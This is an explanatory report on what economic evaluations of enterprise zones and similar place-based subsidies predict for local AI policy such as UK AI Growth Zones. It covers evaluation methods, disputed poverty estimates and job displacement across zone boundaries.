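# What evaluations of economic zones predict for local AI transition policy

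## What economic zones are and what local AI transition policy wants from them

Place-based policy is public support that a firm or person receives because of their location. Its best-known form is the enterprise zone, an area where firms get tax breaks or lighter rules. American states began setting up enterprise zones in the early 1980s, many of them in poor urban neighbourhoods. Politicians on the left and right liked the idea that removing tax and other barriers to private investment would bring back businesses and jobs. The federal government followed with Empowerment Zones in the 1990s and Opportunity Zones from 2018. The UK government now designates AI Growth Zones, which get faster planning and power connections so that companies will build AI data centres there, and both countries pay for local training in using AI. These AI programmes are new, but the older zones have a four-decade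 record. Economists have studied much of it by comparing zones with a comparison group, made up of similar areas or firms without the policy, to estimate what would have happened anyway.

In an economic zone, a government offers an incentive, such as a tax credit for each new worker, to firms or investors inside a set boundary. This makes it cheaper to operate there, so some firms expand and hire, some move in and some change nothing. The gains don't always go to the people the government meant to help. *Do Place-Based Policies Matter?* (Neumark and Simpson, 2015) describes how a hiring credit can raise wages and employment, which draws workers into the area and pushes up rents. Property owners then get part of the benefit, while some original residents have to leave. Economists call this passing of a local subsidy into land and property prices capitalization.

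Whether firms respond to a zone depends on how large the incentive is relative to their costs. Empowerment Zones gave employers a credit of up to $3,000 a year for each worker, calculated on the first $15,000 of pay. The full credit is worth 20% of wages for a job paying $15,000, but only 7.5% for one paying $40,000. *Lessons Learned and Ignored in U.S. Place-Based Policymaking* (Freedman and Neumark, 2024) reviews research showing that many early state zones offered less than the equivalent of a 7% wage cut. An employer loses an advantage of that size if it has to pay slightly more to attract staff to the zone.

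*The Economics of Place-Based Policies* (Gaubert, Hanson and Neumark, 2025) gives two reasons a government might subsidise places instead of giving money to poor people wherever they live. First, firms and workers can become more productive when they cluster, and no single firm takes this benefit to others into account when it picks a site. Second, where poverty is concentrated, subsidising an area may let a government redistribute more effectively. Under the most standard assumptions, however, the clustering argument favours subsidising places that are already productive rather than poor areas. It is also open to the objection that firms which cluster in one town have left another.

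### How the programmes differ

Freedman and Neumark sort American programmes by how a government picks the places, what it offers there, and who may claim it. The table sorts five kinds of programme in the same way. A census tract is a neighbourhood-sized unit that the US Census Bureau uses for statistics.

| Programme | How it picks places | What it offers | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| State enterprise zones (since the early 1980s) | By formula in some states (Texas), by competition or official choice in others (California, Illinois) | Hiring credits, sales or property tax relief, quicker permits | Often any firm in the zone (California, Florida); some states choose among applicants (Texas, Wisconsin) |
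| Empowerment Zones (1990s) | Competition among distressed areas | Hiring credits; in the first round, also block grants of up to $100 million | Zone employers, for workers who both live and work in the zone |
| New Markets Tax Credit | By formula: tracts that meet poverty or income thresholds | Federal tax credits for investment | Investors, through organisations that compete for a share of the credits |
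| Opportunity Zones (from 2018) | State governors choose up to 25% of their low-income tracts, and a few neighbouring ones | Relief from capital gains tax | Any investor who puts gains into a designated tract |
| California Competes Tax Credit (from 2013) | Whole state, with some priority for areas of high poverty or unemployment | State income tax credits, sized for each firm | Firms that officials select, once they meet hiring and investment targets |

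Small zones direct money precisely, but they also let a firm qualify by moving a few streets. Texas and Louisiana define their zones down to the census block group, which may hold only a few hundred people. New Jersey and Mississippi designated whole municipalities or counties, so a firm there would have to move much further. Choosing zones by formula can also produce odd results. Some neighbourhoods around colleges counted as poor enough for the New Markets Tax Credit because students have low incomes. An official with discretion could remove such a tract, but could also add one to help a political ally.

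The type of incentive affects how firms respond. A hiring credit makes workers cheaper. An investment credit makes buildings and machines cheaper, so a firm may use more of those and fewer people, which matters when the investment is a data centre. Zones also differ in what firms must do to get or keep an incentive. Hawaii exempts eligible firms from its general excise tax however much they invest, while Virginia requires them to reach an investment threshold first. California can take credits back from firms that fail to create the promised jobs within five years, or to keep them for three years after that.

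Opportunity Zones offer a by-right incentive, which anyone who meets the rules can claim. California Competes makes conditional awards, for which officials choose the recipients and pay only after the agreed jobs or investment appear. Choosing recipients lets officials try to avoid windfalls, meaning public money for hiring or investment that would have happened without it. But they have to judge what a firm would otherwise have done, and most of the information about that comes from the firm, which wants the money.

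### Three aims of local AI policy

Local AI programmes use these tools for three purposes, often within one announcement. One is to host data centres. The UK government's *AI Growth Zones* (2025) describes a scheme in which regional authorities, local authorities and companies can propose sites at any time, and the government helps the chosen sites with power and planning. In the table's terms, places apply, the offer is mostly speed, and the site's developers receive it.

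Another purpose is to get local firms and workers using AI. The Economic Development Administration's *U.S. Department of Commerce Announces $25 Million Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026) announced a grant competition for training tied to industries that matter to a region's economy. The agency, which runs federal grants for regional development, plans five to eight awards of $1 million to $8 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Skills Training in EDA Programs* (2026). British sums can be much smaller. Four training projects in the town of Barnsley share a little over £800,000, according to the Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders* (2026).

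The remaining purpose is to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. The American precedent with the longest history is Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that from 1962 offered income support and training to people who had lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026) explains in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that such programmes usually respond to large, persistent losses concentrated in an identifiable industry, occupation or place. A zone fits the problem neatly only when the losses are concentrated in a place. Governments do not yet know where the AI losses will fall, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs, partly to find out.

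A zone can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. A data centre can open on time without any nearby resident changing jobs. A firm that adopts AI may grow and hire, or may do the same work with fewer staff. A laid-off bookkeeper may find a good job two towns away, which is a good result for the bookkeeper but does not appear in the zone's employment figures. The UK government deliberately combines the aims. In its policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), it offers up to £5 million per zone for local AI adoption and related schemes, alongside help for data-centre developers, and promises to judge the zones by growth, skills and opportunities for people as well as by infrastructure.

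### Where people work and where they live

Opportunities for people are hard to count, and the number of jobs in an area can be misleading. Workplace jobs are those located in an area, while resident jobs are those held by people who live there, wherever they work.

Suppose a warehouse district has many employers and few homes, and the housing estate beside it has hardly any employers. A subsidised warehouse there in the district hires 100 unemployed people, of whom 10 live in the district, 50 on the estate and 40 in suburbs further out. Workplace jobs rise by 100 in the district and by none on the estate, while resident jobs rise by 10 in the district and by 50 on the estate. If the government drew its zone around the district to help the people living there, counting workplace jobs would make the programme look ten times as effective as it was. If it wanted to help the estate, counting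 workplace jobs on the estate would miss the benefit entirely.

Freedman and Neumark point out that some tracts are dense with jobs while far more have many residents and few jobs, so new hires often live in a different neighbourhood from their employer. Evaluations also usually count the jobs located in an area from employers' records and the jobs held by its residents from household surveys. Two evaluations of the same zone can therefore disagree without either being wrong. The two counts get closer as the area gets bigger, since fewer people commute across a county line than across a tract boundary.

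Even the number of jobs held by residents can mislead, because the people living in an area change. If well-paid people move into a zone and poorer people leave, the employment rate and average earnings rise even though nobody is better off. A useful definition of adaptation therefore tracks the people who lived in the area when the programme began. The area has adapted if their employment and earnings are higher than they would have been without the programme, and if the difference lasts after the subsidy ends. This includes gains by people who move away to better jobs and excludes the salaries of newcomers. The OECD's work on trade and technology shocks similarly separates the effects on individual workers' careers, the mix of employers and regions.

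The condition about lasting effects is hard to meet. Leibenluft describes adjustment aid as helping people adapt to a changed economy, not only compensating them for a loss, and a job that disappears when the tax credit ends has not helped them adapt. Yet Gaubert and colleagues observe that studies of traditional, narrowly targeted zones have seldom examined what remains after the policy ends.

The definition also doesn't cover everything a government might want. The UK government also gives security reasons for hosting data centres, such as protecting sensitive data, and a zone could serve that purpose without helping people who live nearby. A council may collect more tax from a new site, but this counts as adaptation only to the extent that the money improves residents' employment or pay.

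### From announced jobs to residents' jobs

Between a headline job figure and adaptation lie several deductions. Let J be the number of jobs at subsidised firms and b the but-for share, the share of them that would not have existed without the subsidy. Let D be the jobs lost elsewhere because firms moved or lost business to subsidised rivals, r the share of the remaining jobs that goes to the residents the programme meant to help, and C the public cost. Then:

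resident jobs gained = (J × b − D) × r

cost per resident job = C ÷ resident jobs gained

In an invented example, a programme costs £8 million and has 1,000 announced jobs. With a but-for share of 20%, the subsidy causes 200 of them. Subtracting 40 jobs lost elsewhere leaves 160, and half of those, 80, go to the intended residents. The programme costs £8,000 per announced job and £100,000 per resident job. When the but-for share is lower, the losses elsewhere cancel a larger share of the jobs the subsidy causes. At 5%, the subsidy causes 50 jobs, and the same 40 losses leave ten, of which residents get five.

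The Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026) gives a headline figure of more than 3,400 jobs, which is a figure for J. The UK government expects the Scottish development to "support" that many jobs, while a Scottish minister in the same announcement makes the stronger claim of 3,400 "new jobs". Dell will also base its Scottish team in Lanarkshire, which adds workplace jobs there even if every member of the team already works for Dell elsewhere in Scotland.

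Development agencies have long made these deductions under other names. Scottish Enterprise's *Impact Appraisal and Evaluation Guidance* (2024) has separate chapters on deadweight (what would have happened anyway), displacement, leakage (benefits to people outside the target group) and multiplier effects (extra jobs at suppliers and local shops). An analyst would add the multiplier effects before subtracting D. The UK government's *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* collected such figures from over 280 evaluations. In this literature, displacement means the movement of jobs or investment from one place to another, while writers on layoffs, Leibenluft among them, use it for workers losing their jobs.

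The formula simplifies by subtracting D before multiplying by r, which assumes that the intended residents held the same share of the lost jobs as they get of the new ones. If everyone who lost a job lived in another county, the target area would gain 100 resident jobs in the example, not 80, and the other county would lose 40. A council may accept that, but a national government should not, because it pays for the zone and answers to both counties.

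Instead of starting from J, many evaluators measure the change in all jobs in a zone and subtract the change in a comparison group, which already excludes windfalls. Suppose the zone in the example had 10,000 jobs before the programme and 11,000 after it, while similar areas without a programme went from 10,000 to 10,800. The estimated effect is 200 jobs, because the subtraction removes the 800 that firms would have added anyway. Multiplying that 200 by the but-for share would remove windfalls twice and give 40, a fifth of the true effect. Studies that compare firms that won an award with similar applicants that just missed one also exclude windfalls. The calculation should still include the full £8 million cost, because the government paid for all 1,000 jobs. These comparisons do not remove displacement, which can inflate the estimate. If a firm moves ten jobs into the zone from one of the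 comparison areas, the zone gains ten and the comparison area loses ten, so the measured gap between them grows by 20 although no new job exists.

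## Whether enterprise zones create jobs inside their boundaries

Economists have studied enterprise zones more than any other place-based policy, and the better studies of American state zones mostly find that they added few jobs or none. Freedman and Neumark conclude from their review that state zones have generally failed to create jobs. These studies have to estimate what would have happened in the same area without a zone, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. State zones appeared to cut poverty by two percentage points when compared with one set of areas, but the apparent reduction disappeared when the comparison areas were better matched.

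### How evaluators isolate a zone's effect

Comparing job counts from before and after a government designates a zone gives a misleading estimate of the zone's effect, because officials choose places for their recent history as well as their poverty. *Do enterprise zones create jobs?* (Neumark and Kolko, 2010) describes how an area of California could qualify because its economy had recently declined sharply or because it looked ready to grow. Suppose a factory closure raises a town's unemployment rate from its usual 10% to 14%, and the state makes the town a zone that year. If the rate then drifts back to 10%, anyone comparing the two dates would attribute to the zone a four-point fall that would have happened anyway. The same comparison would also overstate the zone's effect in an area chosen for its promise, and could make a useful zone look harmful in an area in long decline.

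The standard remedy is the subtraction from the last section's example, which economists call difference-in-differences:

effect = (Z₁ − Z₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Z is the average outcome in the zones, C is the average in the comparison areas, and 0 and 1 mark the dates before and after designation. The zones can be much poorer than the comparison areas, since any fixed gap cancels out. But the method needs parallel trends, meaning that without the programme both groups would have changed by the same amount. If instead the zones would have changed by g and the comparison areas by h, the formula gives the true effect plus (g − h).

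Nobody can observe g, because the zones got the programme. Evaluators instead check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more plausible but not proven, since a shock that hits only one group after designation would still bias the estimate.

Much therefore depends on the comparison areas. Neighbouring areas share the zone's regional economy, but they are often better off, and they may lose firms to the zone, which exaggerates its effect. Unsuccessful applicants are closer in kind, though they can still differ. In the 1980s, unemployment rose by about three percentage points less in areas that failed to win a federal Empowerment Zone, or won one only later, than in those that won one in the first round. A more flexible approach gives each possible comparison area a weight:

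effect = average change in the zones − Σ wᵢ × (change in comparison area i)

The weights add up to one and are largest for the areas that most resembled the zones beforehand. Researchers often set them using a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that an area with given characteristics would become a zone. In the simplest version, they pair each zone with the area whose score is closest to its own. Two areas may both have had 18% poverty in 1990 while poverty was rising in one and falling in the other, so matching on poverty in that year alone misses the difference. Neumark and Young (2019), in *Enterprise zones, poverty, and labor market outcomes*, found that almost no earlier American study of enterprise zones had matched on past trends.

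Where a formula picks the zones, evaluators can use regression discontinuity. Imagine a state that offers zone benefits in every neighbourhood with a poverty rate of at least 20%. A neighbourhood at 20.1% should be much like one at 19.9%, apart from the benefits. Researchers fit a line through the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measure the jump between them:

effect at the cutoff = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

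Comparing places just above and just below a poverty cutoff requires that nothing else changes at the cutoff, though the two groups needn't share a trend far from it. Several programmes use poverty thresholds, so a jump at one of them could combine the effects of two subsidies. The estimate also applies only to places near the threshold, and the effect in a neighbourhood with 45% poverty could be quite different.

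All these methods need an accurate map of the zone. Zone borders in California follow individual streets, but many researchers have approximated them with postal codes or census tracts. Neumark and Kolko cite a calculation by the economist Joel Elvery that the postal codes touching a zone cover six times the zone's area. Counting firms outside the border as if they were inside pushes the estimated effect towards zero, so a null result from such a study is weak evidence that the zone did nothing.

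### What happened in California, Florida and Texas

California is a good place to look for an effect because its hiring credit was unusually generous. An employer in a zone could claim 50% of a qualifying worker's wages in the first year, and the rate fell by 10 percentage points a year until it reached zero after five years. The state counted wages only up to 150% of the minimum wage. With a minimum wage of $6, an employer could claim $9,000 in the first year for a full-time worker paid $9 an hour. Workers qualified if they had been unemployed for long enough, belonged to groups such as veterans or people on welfare-to-work schemes, or, from 1997, lived in a designated low-income area, which did not have to be the zone itself.

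Neumark and Kolko mapped the zone borders street by street and located nearly every business in the state from 1992 to 2004. They compared each zone with a narrow strip just outside it. They also compared the original parts of a zone with areas that joined it later, which they considered the more reliable test because both had been suitable for designation. They accounted for redevelopment areas and federal zones that overlapped with the state's zones. Their estimates of the effect on jobs in a zone ranged from a 1.7% loss to a 1.8% gain, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also found no shift in employment towards the low-wage workers whom the credit made cheaper to hire.

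Those figures measure workplace jobs. Elvery (2009), in *The impact of enterprise zones on resident employment*, tested whether people living in the zones of California and Florida were more likely to have a job. He first modelled each person's chance of employment from their own characteristics, then used propensity scores to match zone neighbourhoods to similar ones elsewhere. Both states offered especially strong incentives to hire disadvantaged workers, yet he found no evidence that either programme raised residents' employment, and his estimates for both were slightly negative. He did not compare the same neighbourhoods before and after designation, so his result depends more on the quality of the matching than Neumark and Kolko's does.

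Texas did better. Matthew Freedman's 2013 study used regression discontinuity, which the state's formula for choosing zones made possible. He found that employment among zone residents grew 1% to 2.2% a year faster than it would have otherwise, although not all of his estimates were statistically significant. Over six years, that would add 18 to 42 employed residents to a block group that started with 300. He estimated that poverty fell by 3.3 percentage points, but the margin of error was so wide that it may not have fallen at all. Texas also required participating firms to draw 25% to 35% of new employees from zone residents or disadvantaged people. That rule may have helped residents, but Freedman and Neumark think it probably also explains why large retail chains took up the programme so heavily.

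A few other studies found gains. Suzanne O'Keefe estimated in 2004 that employment in California's zones grew about 3% a year faster for the first six years, then about 3% a year slower in years seven through thirteen. She matched areas on their level of employment but not on their earlier growth, so some of the early gain may reflect trends that began before the zones. In Colorado, Stephen Billings compared businesses within a quarter of a mile of either side of a zone border. New establishments inside the zone had between 1.5 and 1.8 more employees each, while employment at existing ones barely changed. The same pattern would appear if new firms that would have created jobs nearby anyway chose the zone side of the border.

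### The dispute over large gains

In 2011 John Ham, Charles Swenson and two colleagues published *Government programs can improve local labor markets*, which contradicted most of this research. They studied zones that 13 states had created in the 1990s, together with two kinds of federal zone. They estimated that the state zones had cut the poverty rate by 6.1 percentage points in areas where it averaged around 18%. A fall of about a third would be an extraordinarily large effect for a modest tax credit.

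Their method was a triple difference. They took the change in the zones between 1990 and 2000, subtracted the change in the same places between 1980 and 1990, and then subtracted the same calculation for the comparison areas:

effect = [(Z₂₀₀₀ − Z₁₉₉₀) − (Z₁₉₉₀ − Z₁₉₈₀)] − [(C₂₀₀₀ − C₁₉₉₀) − (C₁₉₉₀ − C₁₉₈₀)]

This correction makes sense if the zones were on a steady trend of their own. If poverty there would have risen one point per decade faster than elsewhere, the formula removes that point. But it doubles the error from a temporary shock in 1990, because the 1990 figure enters the calculation twice. The zone had no effect in the town whose unemployment went from 10% to 14% and back to 10%. If the comparison places stayed at 8% throughout, difference-in-differences gives a fall of four points and the triple difference gives a fall of eight.

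Neumark and Young reworked the analysis and found an error in the data. Ham's team had recorded average poverty in the zone tracts in 1990 as 25.7%, when the correct figure was 17.8%. Their 1990 figure for the nearest neighbouring tracts was also too high, but by less. Because the estimate counts 1990 twice, the uneven error produced a large apparent fall in poverty. With correct data, the estimated reduction shrank from 6.1 points to about 1.7. Ham's team confirmed the mistake and issued new estimates.

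The second problem was that the comparison areas had fared better than the zones even before the zones existed. During the 1980s, poverty rose by 1.1 percentage points in the tracts that later became state zones and fell by 0.4 points in the nearest tracts. Unemployment rose in both, but about three times as much in the future zones. Economists call this pattern an Ashenfelter dip, after Orley Ashenfelter's 1978 work on training programmes. People tend to enrol in training after a bad year, and their earnings would often recover without it. States seem to have chosen zones in a similar way, picking tracts that had just had a bad decade.

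To deal with the dip, Neumark and Young used propensity scores to match each zone tract to another on the 1980 and 1990 values of five outcomes, which also matches the change between those years. With corrected data, Ham's method had shown poverty falling by two points and average household earnings rising by about $1,500. With matching, poverty rose by 0.6 points and earnings fell by about $600, though neither estimate was distinguishable from zero. The only remaining benefit was a fall in unemployment of about one percentage point, half the fall estimated with Ham's method.

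Ham and his colleagues had anticipated the dip and tried to remove it with instrumental variables, a technique that uses only the part of zone designation that outside factors can predict. Their outside factors were the 1980 values of other outcomes. To estimate the effect on poverty, for example, they used 1980 unemployment. This works only if those values are unrelated to the temporary shocks in poverty, which is hard to believe, since a factory closure raises both unemployment and poverty. They left these estimates out of their correction and said they now expected them to perform poorly in samples of this size.

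The original results are also doubtful because larger incentives did not bring larger gains. Poverty fell most, by 20 points, in federal Enterprise Communities, which received about $3 million each and had no hiring tax credit of their own. It fell by less than nine points in Empowerment Zones, which had up to $100 million and a credit. Freedman and Neumark add that, among the state programmes, some of the largest employment gains occurred where hiring credits were small or absent, while California's gains were among the smallest. Recovery from a bad decade could easily produce this pattern, but firms responding to incentives would not.

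The re-analysis is the more convincing of the two, but it uses data from only two years before the zones began, a decade apart, so it cannot show whether an area had already started to recover by 1989. Matching also can't account for what officials knew about a place that the census did not record. David Neumark is an author of the re-analysis, the main California study and several reviews that reject large gains. Because he contributed to so much of this evidence, independent null results matter more. These include Elvery's results and a 2004 study by Robert Greenbaum and John Engberg, which found no significant effect on employment across urban zones in six states.

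### Thirteen states over twenty years

A subsidy might need longer than a decade to start a local recovery. Neumark and Young (2020), in *Heterogeneous Effects of State Enterprise Zone Programs*, tested this by following the same kind of matched tracts to 2010. From an initial 13 states, their cleanest sample excludes Illinois, which lacked usable tracts, and Massachusetts and Wisconsin, where they could not establish which other areas later became zones. In the remaining ten states, it excludes comparison tracts that later became zones.

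By 2000, unemployment in the zones was about one percentage point lower than in the matched tracts, but poverty was no lower, slightly fewer residents were employed, and average household earnings were about $1,400 lower. The lower unemployment rate on its own is weak evidence of job creation, because the rate can also fall when jobless residents stop looking for work or move away. By 2010, the zones were worse off than the matched tracts on every measure. Unemployment was 1.6 points higher, poverty was 2.5 points higher, and there were about 120 fewer employed residents per tract.

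The 2010 figures do not prove that zones do harm. Of the 1,618 zone tracts in the sample, 981 are in Ohio and 325 in California, so the ten-state average mostly reflects those two states. In Ohio, the number of employed residents was about 200 lower per tract, which is a large and statistically clear loss. In California the loss was 66, with a standard error of 67, which is consistent with no effect. Tax credits are unlikely to have caused the Ohio loss. More plausibly, the matched tracts, many of them in other states, changed differently over the two decades for reasons that their 1980 and 1990 figures could not predict. Still, the long-run results are evidence against the hope that a zone starts growth that continues on its own.

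Neumark and Young also tried to find out which programme features worked by estimating an effect for each state and relating it to what the state offered. They learned little because the programmes were too few and too alike. Every state gave investment credits, and all ten in the cleanest sample also gave hiring credits, leaving no states without these credits for comparison. Rules requiring firms to hire zone residents showed no consistent benefit, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that such rules fail.

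### Precise zeros and noisy ones

When researchers report "no significant effect", they may have ruled out a large effect or been unable to detect one, and the standard error shows which. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate and gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The table applies this to the studies above, using the standard errors that Neumark and Young collected for California, Florida and Texas and those from their own work on ten states.

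| Programme and outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval or margin |
|---|---|---|
| California, jobs at workplaces in zones | −1.7% to +1.8% | Between 7 and 15 points either side |
| California, residents' employment rate | −2.6% to −0.4% | Between 2 and 5 points either side |
| Florida, residents' employment rate | −4% to −1% | Between 2 and 5 points either side |
| Texas, yearly growth in residents' employment | +1% to +2.2% | Between 1 and 2 points either side |
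| Texas, poverty rate | −3.3 points | −10.7 to +4.1 points |
| Ten states to 2000, employed residents per tract | −25 | −56 to +7 |
| Ten states to 2000, unemployment rate | −1.1 points | −1.7 to −0.4 points |
| Hawaii only to 2000, employed residents per tract | +313 | −425 to +1,050 |

The California estimate for workplace jobs is close to zero, but the data are also consistent with a 5% gain, which most governments would welcome. Hawaii has only nine zone tracts, so its estimate is almost uninformative. The ten-state estimate for employed residents is much more precise. Its upper limit is seven extra employed residents per tract, and a typical census tract has about 4,000 people, so it rules out any gain large enough to notice locally. This is the closest result in this literature to a precise zero, but it is an average dominated by Ohio and California, and it holds only if the matching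 is sound.

The positive result for Texas is broadly compatible with the others, because the confidence intervals for California leave room for a gain of a few percent. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies may be noise in estimates of a small effect. Neumark and Simpson (2015), in *Place-Based Policies*, described the evidence on enterprise zones as very mixed. That is still fair for individual studies, but averages across states are clearer and less encouraging.

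### Why firms did not respond

The simplest explanation is that many incentives were small. As the last section noted, a large group of early state programmes offered incentives worth less than a 7% cut in wages. If a 10% fall in labour costs leads firms to employ 5% more people, a 7% subsidy on every job in a zone would raise employment by 3.5%. If only half of employers claimed it, the gain would be under 2%, well inside the margin of error of the best California estimates. Some programmes may therefore have had real effects too small for any evaluation to detect.

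The gain could also be smaller than that, because firms choosing a site consider rents, transport and customers as well as tax. Freedman and Neumark cite an early study of state zones, which concluded that their tax and regulatory relief was too limited to majorly influence where firms located.

Small incentives can't be the whole explanation, because Neumark and Kolko found no job gains in California, where the credit was several times what the typical early zone offered. Over five years it came to 30% of the pay of a worker on $9 an hour. The credit covered wages only up to a cap, so it was a smaller share of pay for better-paid workers. In the first year, an employer got $9,000 for a qualifying worker on either $9 or $27 an hour, which was about 17% of pay at the higher wage.

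Part of the reason may be that employers claimed the credit for workers they had already hired. California let firms apply up to four years after hiring someone. Tax-service companies advertised their ability to find forgotten claims, and firms claimed a substantial share of the credits this way. When an employer learned of the credit only after hiring someone, the state paid for a hire that the credit could not have caused.

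Some zone managers charged fees to approve paperwork for businesses in other zones, which gave them a reason to seek claims that did nothing for employment in their own. Kolko and Neumark surveyed zone managers for *Do Some Enterprise Zones Create Jobs?* and found better employment results where managers did more marketing and outreach. Where managers put more effort into helping firms get hiring credits, any gain was smaller or absent. There were few zones and managers chose their own priorities, so this correlation does not show that those priorities caused the results. But it fits the idea that a credit can affect hiring only if the employer knows about it beforehand.

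A hiring credit can also reward turnover. California's credit was largest in a worker's first year and started again with each new hire. An employer who kept one $9-an-hour worker for five years would collect $27,000, while one who replaced that worker every year would collect $9,000 each time, or $45,000 for the same job. Hiring and training costs would reduce the difference, though not by much in work that takes a day to learn. Neumark has found some evidence of this behaviour, which economists call churning, under general hiring credits outside zones. States can discourage it by paying only for net growth in a firm's workforce or by refusing credits to firms that don't keep their subsidised staff. Both rules require records that small employers may find too much trouble to keep.

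Narrow eligibility may also stigmatize the people who qualify. In an American experiment that Gary Burtless reported in 1985, some welfare recipients received a voucher that employers could exchange for a hiring subsidy. They were less likely to find work than those without one, perhaps because employers took the voucher as a sign of a poor worker. Nobody has shown that zone credits have this effect, but any scheme that singles out a group for help, such as laid-off workers, could.

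### What the zeros predict for AI programmes

These results apply best to money spread thinly over a local economy. An AI Growth Zone can get £5 million for local AI adoption, which is a one-off £100 per job in an area with 50,000 jobs. State zones mostly failed to raise employment measurably with incentives roughly equal to a 7% wage subsidy, which would be worth £2,100 every year on a £30,000 salary. An AI adoption fund on this scale is therefore unlikely to visibly change the local employment rate, even if some firms use the money well.

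Such a fund could still be worth the money. A 2% gain in the same area would be 1,000 jobs, which would be good value for £5 million, and an evaluation as noisy as California's would probably miss it. The ten-state average makes even a gain of that size look unlikely. However, a training grant or adoption fund differs from a tax credit, and state zones seldom came with training or other help for workers, so their record is weak evidence about programmes built mainly around such help.

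How officials choose places will matter as much as what they offer. If a government sends aid to towns just after a wave of AI layoffs, some of those towns will recover on their own, and a simple before-and-after count will make the aid look successful. If it chooses sites because they already have land, power and interested developers, growth that would have happened anyway will make the programme look better than it is. The dispute over Ham's estimates shows how large these errors can be.

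Evaluations of enterprise zones are least useful for predicting the effects of a single large data centre. Most state zones cut the costs of many ordinary firms by a few percent. A faster grid connection may decide whether a developer can build on a site at all, and no tax credit in these studies had a comparable effect. Planning and power measures could therefore attract investment to a place where wage subsidies had failed. But studies of hiring credits for shops and small factories are little help in predicting whether the data centre would employ many people.

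## Jobs moved from neighbouring areas

Some zones gain firms and jobs, but part of the gain can come from just outside the boundary. This is displacement, the D in the first section's formula. In several careful evaluations, displacement cancelled most or all of the zone's gain.

### How a boundary moves activity

Suppose a courier company is choosing between two industrial estates, a kilometre apart, for a new depot. It expects to make £100,000 a year on the estate outside the zone and £95,000 on the one inside, where the road is worse. A tax break worth £8,000 a year makes the zone site better by £3,000, so the company goes there. It hires the same drivers and serves the same customers as it would have on the other estate. The zone gains 30 jobs that would otherwise have gone next door, and the government gives up £8,000 a year.

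A company that already has a depot outside the zone also has to pay for the move. It will go if:

yearly subsidy > yearly profit lost by changing site + cost of moving, spread over the years

How much activity moves into a zone depends on how many firms see little difference between a site inside it and one outside. A small zone has many such firms around it because, as Freedman and Neumark point out, a business that only crosses the street keeps its staff, its customers and any benefit of being near other firms. In a zone one kilometre square, no business is more than 500 metres from the boundary. Most firms outside a county-sized zone would have to give up some of their staff or customers to move into it.

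Jobs can also move into a zone without any firm relocating. A London School of Economics blog post gives the example of hairdressers. Few people travel far for a haircut, so a salon that expands with public money mostly takes customers from nearby salons, which then need fewer staff. A subsidised manufacturer may also take sales from its rivals, but they are spread across the country or abroad, so neighbouring areas are fairly safe from job losses. A national government should still count the jobs lost at domestic rivals.

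### How displacement distorts an evaluation

Comparing a zone with neighbouring areas exaggerates the zone's effect if jobs have moved into it from those areas. A second comparison area further away can show by how much. Suppose a zone, the area next to it and a similar area five kilometres away each have 1,000 jobs, and none of these totals would have changed without the programme. The programme creates 20 new jobs in the zone and moves another 40 there from the neighbouring area. The zone now has 1,060 jobs, its neighbour has 960 and the distant area still has 1,000.

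zone compared with its neighbour: 60 − (−40) = 100

zone compared with the distant area: 60 − 0 = 60

change in all three areas together: 60 − 40 + 0 = 20

The comparison with the neighbour counts every moved job twice, while the comparison with the distant area counts it once. Only 20 jobs are new. An evaluator who has both comparisons can calculate displacement by subtracting one from the other (100 − 60 = 40 moved jobs). In practice, researchers draw rings around a zone and check whether the nearest ring does worse than those further out. If firms also left the outer rings, this method understates displacement. Neighbours can also gain from a zone, for example if it brings more shoppers to the streets around it, and a comparison with them then makes the zone look less useful than it was.

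The job gains in Texas, which looked better than those in other states, may partly reflect jobs that moved from neighbouring areas. According to Neumark and Simpson, when Matthew Freedman excluded the comparison neighbourhoods closest to the zones, almost none of the employment gains remained statistically significant, and some of the gains for residents shrank or turned negative.

### What happened on the other side of the line

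Hanson and Rohlin (2013), in *Do spatially targeted redevelopment programs spillover?*, studied the tracts bordering federal Empowerment Zones. Those tracts might have declined anyway, so they compared them with tracts bordering areas in other cities that had applied for a zone and failed. The tracts next to the zones lost businesses and jobs relative to the comparison tracts. Neumark and Simpson put the loss at 15 to 37 establishments per tract and, in many of the estimates, 300 to 600 jobs. The loss of businesses is better established than the loss of jobs. The job estimates range from 52 to more than 1,200, only about half are statistically significant, and even the middle of the range is large for a tract with around 4,000 residents.

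Hanson and Rohlin compared the zones directly with these neighbours and found an apparent gain about as large as the neighbours' loss. By the arithmetic above, that leaves almost no gain in the zones themselves. In many of their estimates the losses outside were larger than the gains inside, although in some the net effect was small and positive. Other researchers found similar job losses around zones in Louisville, and a recent study of Opportunity Zones found that losses elsewhere cancelled most of the gains.

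The most detailed British evidence concerns the Local Enterprise Growth Initiative, which spent about £418 million on advice, grants and loans for businesses in deprived parts of 30 English local authorities from 2006 to 2011. *The effects of supporting local business* (Einiö and Overman, 2020) compares employment in one-kilometre-wide rings on both sides of the boundaries of the supported areas. Between 2004 and 2009, employment in the ring just outside fell by about 10% relative to the next ring out. Rings further away had no such loss. Employment just inside the boundary grew by about 15 percentage points more than just outside it.

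Councils had to compete for this money, and a council that writes good bids may also run its economy well. Einiö and Overman therefore ran a second test using the eligibility rule, which let a council bid only if it ranked among the 50 most deprived on at least one of eleven indices. They compared areas on either side of that cutoff and found an even larger gap in job growth at the boundary, but none between one and three kilometres from it.

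Supported areas as a whole gained no detectable employment, with an estimated rise of 2% over five years and a 95% interval from about −2% to +6%. The ring just inside the boundary held only about 3% of the supported areas' jobs, so even a large shift there hardly affected the total. By 2012, a year after the programme ended, the gap at the boundary had disappeared.

The number of businesses near the boundary had barely changed, which suggests that supported firms took trade from unsupported ones. About 80% of the business support went to local services, where firms can easily take trade from each other. Einiö and Overman add that British firms typically rented premises on five-year terms, so an existing firm could expand before its rent went up, while a new one would have faced the higher rent at once.

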